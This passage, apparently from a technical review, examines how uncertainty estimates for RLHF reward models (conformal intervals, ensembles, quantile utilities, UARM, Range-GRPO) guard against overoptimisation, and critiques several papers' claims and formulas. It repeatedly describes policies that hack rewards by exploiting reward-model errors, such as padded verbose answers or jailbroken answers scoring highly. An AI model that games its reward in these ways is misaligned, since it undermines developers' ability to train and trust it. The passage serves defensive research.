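| Between tasks, CS-WCP | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

Most of the improvement comes from making the prediction sets more cautious. On the artificial shifts, ordinary conformal prediction with a 92.5% target produced sets of the same size, and its coverage fell below 90% in 16 cases. On the transfers between tasks, the sets averaged 1.87 labels and carry little information, because a procedure that ignored the input and returned both labels 96.2% of the time, and neither otherwise, would have the same coverage with an average size of 1.92.

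Shihab and Afrin also prove that this is unavoidable without assumptions about the labels. If the labels for a given input can change arbitrarily, any method with 90% coverage on a yes-or-no label needs an average set size of at least 1.8. Labels from the new data can still reveal violations of such assumptions. An audit using these labels found evidence against the group model in 71 of the 336 transfers between tasks, and in none of the artificial shifts.

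### Feedback between labels and policy

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new policy is fixed independently of the calibration labels. This assumption fails if the developer trains a reward model on those labels or uses them to choose a checkpoint. According to Prinster and colleagues, Fannjiang and colleagues first formalised this problem in 2022 as feedback covariate shift, for one round of optimisation. Prinster and colleagues extended the theory to several rounds in 2024.

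The rank argument requires swapping the new response with a calibration response. If the calibration labels influenced the policy, each swap could have produced a different policy, so the exact weights must account for every ordering of the data. Computing them is intractable for a large model. When the only goal is to produce intervals, keeping the calibration labels out of training and selection leaves only ordinary covariate shift.

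### Limiting the policy instead of the interval

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, deliberately uses the labels to choose the policy and accounts for that choice. It starts with a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose average loss is acceptable and an optimised policy $\pi_t$ whose loss is unknown. The method then caps how much more likely any response can become:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(y \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\big).$$

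A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and only C is harmful. The safe policy gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the optimised policy gives them 10%, 10% and 80%. With $\beta = 2$, the capped values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which rescale to 25%, 25% and 50%. C is now five times as likely as under the safe policy, so the final ratio can exceed $\beta$. Keeping the probability of a harmful response at 20% requires $\beta = 0.5$, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%.

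The developer doesn't know in advance which responses are harmful, so the method estimates the average loss from labelled responses of the safe policy. It raises $\beta$ step by step from a very small value, and stops before the first value that fails

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i^{(\beta)}\,\ell_i + \tilde w_{\max}^{(\beta)}\,B \le \alpha,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss of calibration response $i$, $\tilde w_i^{(\beta)}$ its normalised weight and $B$ the largest possible loss. The last term has the same purpose as the mass at infinity. It assumes the worst about the new response, with $\tilde w_{\max}^{(\beta)}$ as the largest weight that response could have.

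Rejection sampling then draws responses from the capped policy without computing its normalising constant. The optimised policy proposes a response, and the system accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$. At $\beta = 0.5$ in the example, it accepts a quarter of the proposals, so each response takes four attempts on average. Proposing from the safe policy instead would take two attempts on average, and is generally more efficient when $\beta$ is small.

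The guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when a different response replaces one calibration response. If $\alpha = 0.1$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 14.5% instead of 10%. The theorem also requires that:

- the safe policy's average loss is at most $\alpha$
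- each policy can produce everything the others can
- some value of $\beta$ passes the check
- the weights are exact
- the source of prompts doesn't change

Prinster and colleagues call the exact weights intractable. They approximate the past policies with a single mixture and estimate $\tilde w_{\max}^{(\beta)}$ from samples, so the theorem does not strictly cover the procedure they ran.

### Three experiments on risk control

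Only two of the three experiments in the main text of Prinster and colleagues' paper limit a policy. The other tests a related method for choosing which claims to keep in medical answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Over 25 random splits, the share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below each target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

The second experiment controlled which examples a regression model selected for labelling, on three tabular datasets. The method kept infeasible selections within the 20% limit while prediction error fell. On some datasets, the error was lower than without the limit, perhaps because the model wasted fewer selections on infeasible examples.

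In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 tokens, and a synthetic function that imitates the design of biological molecules scored them. Without control, more than 80% of the sequences were soon infeasible. The method kept the share of infeasible sequences near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% slightly improved the best result. A filter for harmful responses would need a far lower limit, and this tiny model differs greatly from a chat assistant trained on human ratings.

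The method could also limit how often reward intervals miss, although these experiments control other losses. The loss would be 1 when a fixed interval misses the label and 0 otherwise. If the intervals cover 95% of labels under the original policy, the developer could raise $\beta$ until the estimated miss rate reaches 10%. Capping would also limit how much the weights concentrate on a few responses. If no response becomes more than $R$ times as likely, the effective sample size is at least about $n/R$, or a fifth of the calibration data when $R = 5$.

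The same limit restricts what the policy can learn. If the safe policy writes a certain kind of excellent answer 1% of the time, a policy with $R = 5$ can write it at most 5% of the time. A developer who needs a larger change will probably have to collect new labels.

| Method | Human labels needed | Main assumptions | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Old labels only | Exact density ratios; ratings of a given text don't change | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, often with very wide intervals |
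| Reweighting judgement states | Old labels only | Labels for a given state don't change; accurate weights | Coverage near $1-\alpha$ if both hold |
| Adaptive conformal inference | New labels throughout training | Labels from a random sample of current responses | A long-run average near $1-\alpha$ |
| Ordinary CQR at a checkpoint | A few hundred new labels per checkpoint | The policy doesn't change afterwards | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for that checkpoint |
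| Widening for a density ratio of at most $R$ | Old labels only | $R$ is known; ratings of a given text don't change | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, using intervals with miss rate $\alpha/R$ |
| CS-WCP | Old labels only | Fixed groups; little change within them | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\delta-\tau-\kappa$ |
| Conformal Policy Control | Labels from the safe policy | A safe starting policy; exact weights; a stable choice of $\beta$ | Average loss of at most $\alpha$ plus a stability term |

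## Using interval width in training and response selection

During optimisation, a developer can use the lower end of the interval as the reward, reduce how much the policy learns from responses with wide intervals, or weight comparisons between responses by the widths of the responses' intervals.

If each text's score is already its correct average label, a developer who cares only about the average can pick the highest score and ignore interval width. Width can help a developer who wants to avoid very low ratings, even if the average falls somewhat. It can also help if scores are less accurate where intervals are wide. In the earlier Gaussian example, the score is the true reward plus an error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for some responses and 2 for others. Among responses that score 3, the average true reward is then 2.4 for the first group and 0.6 for the second.

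### Penalties from ensembles of reward models

Early work measured uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores. Suppose four models score a response 6 and a fifth, faulty model scores it 16:

- The mean is 8, so a policy still gains by exploiting the faulty model.
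- Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, 6.
- Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. The variance is 16, so a multiplier of 0.1 gives 6.4.

The experiments extended the gold-reward setup of Gao and colleagues, adding 25% label noise in some runs. For best-of-n, the two conservative rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. For PPO, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

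Using the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models is safe as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles because all the members made similar errors. In those cases, the scores can have low variance and still be wrong.

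Ensembles also need a lot of memory and computation, since each member adds to both. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore uses an uncertainty estimate that can be added to a single trained reward model. Quantile models also need little extra memory and computation, but they measure something different, mainly how much the labels vary.

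### Rewarding the lower part of the distribution

The simplest pessimistic reward is a lower quantile. In the earlier test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, ranking by the 1% quantile roughly halved how often a jailbroken answer beat a safe one. CQR calibration subtracts the same $Q$ from the lower end of every interval, so it doesn't change this ranking or the response best-of-n picks, unless clipping creates ties.

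Dorka uses an exponential utility instead:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the predicted distribution of rewards and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on low ones. With $\lambda = 5$ and rewards from 0 to 1, a fall from 1 to 0.8 lowers the utility by 0.01, while a fall from 0.2 to 0 lowers it by 0.63. A response that half the raters give 0.2 and half give 1 has a mean of 0.6, but its utility equals that of a response that everyone rates 0.34.

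The utility can reflect low ratings that a quantile misses. If 4% of raters give a response 0 and the rest give it 1, the 5% quantile is 1, but the exact utility is as low as for a response that everyone rates 0.61. However, Dorka approximates the expectation from QRM's quantiles, the lowest of which is the 5% quantile, so in practice this method would miss those low ratings too. QRM also averages quantiles across attributes, which can hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness before the utility is computed.

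Dorka tested the idea by training two policies with the same QRM, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. One policy received the mean of QRM's distribution as its reward, and the other, risk-aware policy received the exponential utility. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt, and Dorka used one other response. The risk-aware policy finished with higher predicted quantiles at every level shown, from 5% to 25%, and a similar mean reward.

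Dorka concludes that the risk-aware policy writes fewer extremely poor responses. The evidence is weak because it consists of quantiles predicted by the same QRM that supplied the reward. A policy trained to raise QRM's lower quantiles should raise them whether or not its responses improve. Testing whether people would give the risk-aware policy fewer very low ratings would require human ratings of both policies' responses.

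### A common formula for pessimistic rewards

Dorka's utility is closely related to the ensemble rules. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who changes the predicted reward distribution $p$ to make the reward as low as possible, but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

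$\tilde r$ ranks responses exactly as Dorka's utility does with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the worst-case rule. If the reward distribution is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ equals the mean minus the variance penalty $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

The variance penalty can be very inaccurate for other distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 8 and two score it 2. At $\beta = 10$, the exact formula and the variance penalty both give about 6.5. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exact formula gives 2.8, but the variance penalty gives 0.4, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The variance estimate is also unreliable for small ensembles, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

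Hahami and colleagues scale the penalty by $1/(2\beta)$ and set $\beta$ equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy. They call this size principled, which overstates what they derive, since they acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and are set equal for simplicity. They also show that, for a normal distribution, a Bayesian derivation instead gives a bonus of the same size, so the mathematics doesn't settle whether uncertainty should lower the reward. They recommend lowering it to protect against reward hacking, but stress that this works only if the variance tracks the reward model's epistemic uncertainty.

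### Shrinking the learning signal for wide intervals

UARM leaves the score alone and changes how much the policy learns from it. It modifies the advantage that GRPO gives each response in a group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

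One overestimated response can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the earlier example from Pan and colleagues, the verbose answer scores 20 and the concise, helpful one scores 8. The mean score of the four responses is 9, so the verbose answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the helpful one gets −0.15, and training discourages the better answer.

UARM converts the width $\varphi_i$ of each calibrated interval into a noise variance $v_i$. It then subtracts the average noise variance $\bar v$ from the group's variance, which leaves a signal variance $s^2$:

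$$v_i = \Big(\frac{\varphi_i}{z}\Big)^2, \qquad s^2 = \max\big(0,\; \sigma^2 - \bar v\big) + \zeta .$$

Here $z$ is 1.645 for 90% intervals and $\zeta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = w_i\,\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}, \qquad w_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v_i},$$

so the weight $w_i$ shrinks as the interval widens.

Pan and colleagues make an error when converting width to noise. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends $z$ standard deviations on each side of the mean, so its full width is $2z$ standard deviations. They divide the full width by $z$, which doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance.

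The example doesn't include interval widths, so suppose the verbose answer's interval is 16.45 points wide and the other three are each 3.29 points wide. The correct standard deviations are then 5 and 1.

| Response | GRPO | UARM as published | UARM with width divided by $2z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose, score 20 | +1.66 | +0.38 | +1.08 |
| Helpful, score 8 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

UARM weakens the push towards the verbose answer. But that answer remains the only one with a positive advantage, and training now discourages the helpful answer slightly more. Every weight is positive and the group mean still includes the inflated score, so no advantage can change sign. If the verbose answer's interval were wider than about 21 points, the average noise under the published formula would exceed the group's variance, and all four advantages would fall almost to zero.

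The quadrupled noise could make that common. In the more certain half of HelpSteer, the root mean squared error of UARM's predictions was 0.62 points. Intervals that match normally distributed errors of this size are about 2 points wide. At that width, the published formula removes nearly all the signal from any group whose scores have a standard deviation below 1.2 points, which is a large spread on a scale from 0 to 4. The corrected formula does so when the standard deviation is below 0.6 points.

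Subtracting the noise is questionable even with the right conversion. It assumes that the scores are the true rewards plus noise, and so vary more than the true rewards, but predictions fitted to labels usually vary less than the labels. In the Gaussian example, the best prediction of the true reward is half the score. This prediction has a variance of 0.5, and the true reward varies around it with a variance of 0.5. Subtracting one variance from the other gives an estimated signal of zero, even though the prediction explains half of the variance in the true reward.

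The abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves downstream alignment compared with standard GRPO. The experiments don't test either claim, because they train no policy and measure only how well the reward model predicts labels in existing datasets. The limitations section leaves broader evaluation of online RLHF to future work.

### Comparing intervals in pairs

Lee and colleagues point out that UARM cannot reverse a misleading advantage. In Range-GRPO, each response has an interval with midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$, and its advantage is

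$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i} \omega_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda},$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly width matters. If every interval has zero width, this reduces to the advantage in Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

In their example, three responses have the intervals $[0.30, 1.00]$, $[0.50, 0.56]$ and $[0.40, 0.46]$, with midpoints 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. The average midpoint is 0.5367, so Dr.GRPO gives the response at 0.53 an advantage of −0.0067. With $\lambda = 1$, Range-GRPO gives a weight of 0.7246 to its comparison with the response at 0.65, which has a wide interval, and 0.9434 to its comparison with the response at 0.43. Its advantage becomes

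$$\frac{0.7246 \times (-0.12) + 0.9434 \times 0.10}{3} \approx +0.0025 .$$

The true rewards in this example are 0.54, 0.56 and 0.40, so the positive sign is right. But Lee and colleagues chose those values, and the intervals alone give little reason to prefer either sign. If the other two midpoints are correct, the response at 0.53 is above average only if the uncertain response's true reward is below 0.63, which is near the middle of its interval. They also show a case from their training logs in which a correct answer's advantage changes from negative to positive, but by the formula it changes only from about −0.002 to +0.003, which would barely affect training.

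Range-GRPO can't discourage the response with the highest midpoint either, since that response wins every comparison. With the widths assumed above for the verbose answer and $\lambda = 5$, the helpful answer's advantage rises to +0.20, but the verbose answer's is still +3.7. With $\lambda = 20$, the helpful answer's advantage is negative again, at −0.29.

Clipping the intervals to the range from 0 to 1 can move their midpoints toward 0.5. With a margin of 0.45 on each side, a prediction of 0.95 becomes $[0.50, 1]$, with a midpoint of 0.75, and a prediction of 0.05 becomes $[0, 0.50]$, with a midpoint of 0.25. A policy rewarded on the midpoint could therefore raise the reward of a bad response by making its score more uncertain.

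### What the Range-GRPO experiments show

The toy task of choosing one of ten words is the cleaner comparison because every method built intervals the same way. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Reward | Advantage rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Range-GRPO | 39.4% ± 7.7 |
| Midpoint | Dr.GRPO | 31.8% ± 14.1 |
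| Lower end | Dr.GRPO | 30.3% ± 7.7 |
| Upper end | Dr.GRPO | 29.8% ± 4.8 |
| Lower end | GRPO | 27.6% ± 2.8 |
| Upper end | GRPO | 24.6% ± 2.7 |
| Midpoint | GRPO | 24.0% ± 7.6 |
| Midpoint | UARM | 20.4% ± 3.6 |

Range-GRPO's lead of 7.6 points over midpoints is smaller than the standard error of the difference, about 9 points. Its lead of 19 points over UARM is more convincing. Pessimism made little difference, since policies rewarded with the lower end of the interval did about as well as those rewarded with the upper end. UARM, which modifies ordinary GRPO, did no better than ordinary GRPO with the midpoint.

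UARM's result may partly reflect the conversion error, because Lee and colleagues kept the published formula. UARM's intervals were 0.43 wide on average. At that width, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.26, when the correct figure is 0.13. The midpoints in a group must vary by more than the calculated noise to leave any real signal.

The larger experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics prompts and 1,024 unlabelled prompts from other subjects. TraPO, the strongest competing method, selects unlabelled prompts whose training progress resembles that of labelled ones.

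| Method | Average, mathematics | Average, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Range-GRPO | 42.7 | 56.6 |
| TraPO | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| UARM | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Training with labels for all prompts | 41.9 | 57.8 |

These results are promising for Range-GRPO as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the pairwise rule. Lee and colleagues ran each of their own configurations only once. Range-GRPO's intervals came from a separate language-model judge, while UARM's came from a quantile model trained on yes-or-no labels. Range-GRPO's learning rate was also three times UARM's. The comparison doesn't include a run that keeps Range-GRPO's judge and intervals but uses only the midpoints as rewards, which would isolate the effect of width.

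UARM also works poorly with yes-or-no labels, because the median doesn't show how likely an answer is to be correct and the 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 unless the model is nearly sure. The published formula turns that width into a noise variance of 0.37, but rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. A group of answers with such intervals would therefore give almost no learning signal.

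### When the policy exploits the width

Once interval width affects training, optimisation can exploit errors in the width as well as errors in the score. The policy may then produce responses with high scores and narrow intervals, both of which may be wrong.

Pessimism can then make selection worse. In the earlier example of linear quantile heads, a 500-word answer had the interval $[2.5, 3.5]$ and a padded 1,000-word answer had $[4, 4]$, although raters might give the padded answer a 2. Ranking by midpoints favours the padded answer by 1 point, and ranking by lower ends favours it by 1.5. UARM would give the padded answer full weight because its interval has no width. Marginal coverage also doesn't guarantee that the lower ends remain reliable after selection. If 95% of labels lie above their lower ends before selection, that share could fall to 44% under best-of-16 in the worst case.

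Pessimism can still remove some exploits. A response that scores highly only because the model's estimate is unreliable loses its advantage if its interval is wide, so the policy can exploit only responses with inflated scores and narrow intervals. How much this helps depends on how rare such responses are, and Eisenstein and colleagues found some that every model in an ensemble scored too highly.

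Another defence of UARM and Range-GRPO is that they don't reward the policy for narrow intervals as such. But they reinforce high-scoring responses faster when the intervals are narrow, and they discourage low-scoring responses less when the intervals are wide. The weaker penalty is a disadvantage when a harmful response correctly receives a low score but has a wide interval.

A better reply is to use an uncertainty estimate that grows away from the training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) assumes that the reward is a linear function $\theta^\top h$ of a fixed embedding $h$ and considers the lowest reward among all plausible values of the weights $\theta$. For the usual elliptical confidence set around the fitted weights $\hat\theta$, this lowest reward is

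$$\hat\theta^\top h - c\,\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h},$$

where $\Sigma$ summarises the embeddings in the training data and $c$ sets the size of the set. The penalty is large in directions that the data barely covers, much like the Bayesian head in *RewardUQ*. The paper argues that its own regularisation method is equivalent to this kind of pessimism under the linear assumption. The protection is only as good as the embedding, because a flaw that leaves $h$ unchanged adds no penalty.

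*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model instead. It trains the policy to get a high reward, fine-tunes the reward model to give that policy's responses a low one, and examines whether the policy could then be trained without a KL penalty. Unlike a fixed interval, this method targets the responses that the policy finds. Keeping the KL penalty seems wiser for a developer whose intervals are fixed, given that Coste and colleagues got their best PPO results by combining it with an ensemble.

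### Disagreement is not a reason to distrust the score

A wide interval may also correctly reflect real disagreement among raters. Suppose thousands of ratings show that half of all people give a kind of joke a 2 and half give it a 9. The mean of 5.5 is well established, but UARM would treat it as a noisy measurement and learn less from it. Training on a lower quantile would steer the policy away from such jokes and towards answers that nobody dislikes, which could make its answers bland.

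Penalising interval width also lowers response quality when the width is unrelated to both the true reward and the error. In the Gaussian example, best-of-16 selects responses with an average true reward of 1.2. Subtracting such a width penalty, with a standard deviation of 1, reduces the average to 1.0.

Dorka replies that avoiding disagreement can be the aim. If a few users find a response seriously harmful, a developer may reasonably reject it even though most people like it. Doing so means deciding whose ratings should count most, which a developer would have to do even with a perfect reward model.

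Rater disagreement and gaps in what a reward model has learned therefore need separate estimates. Lou and colleagues train several reward models that each predict a distribution. The spread within each distribution measures disagreement among raters, while the largest difference between the models' rewards shows where there may be gaps in what they have learned. The researchers use that difference to filter out responses whose scores look unreliable. A developer could instead send those responses to human raters or a stronger judge, and apply a lower quantile only where a minority's low ratings should decide the outcome.
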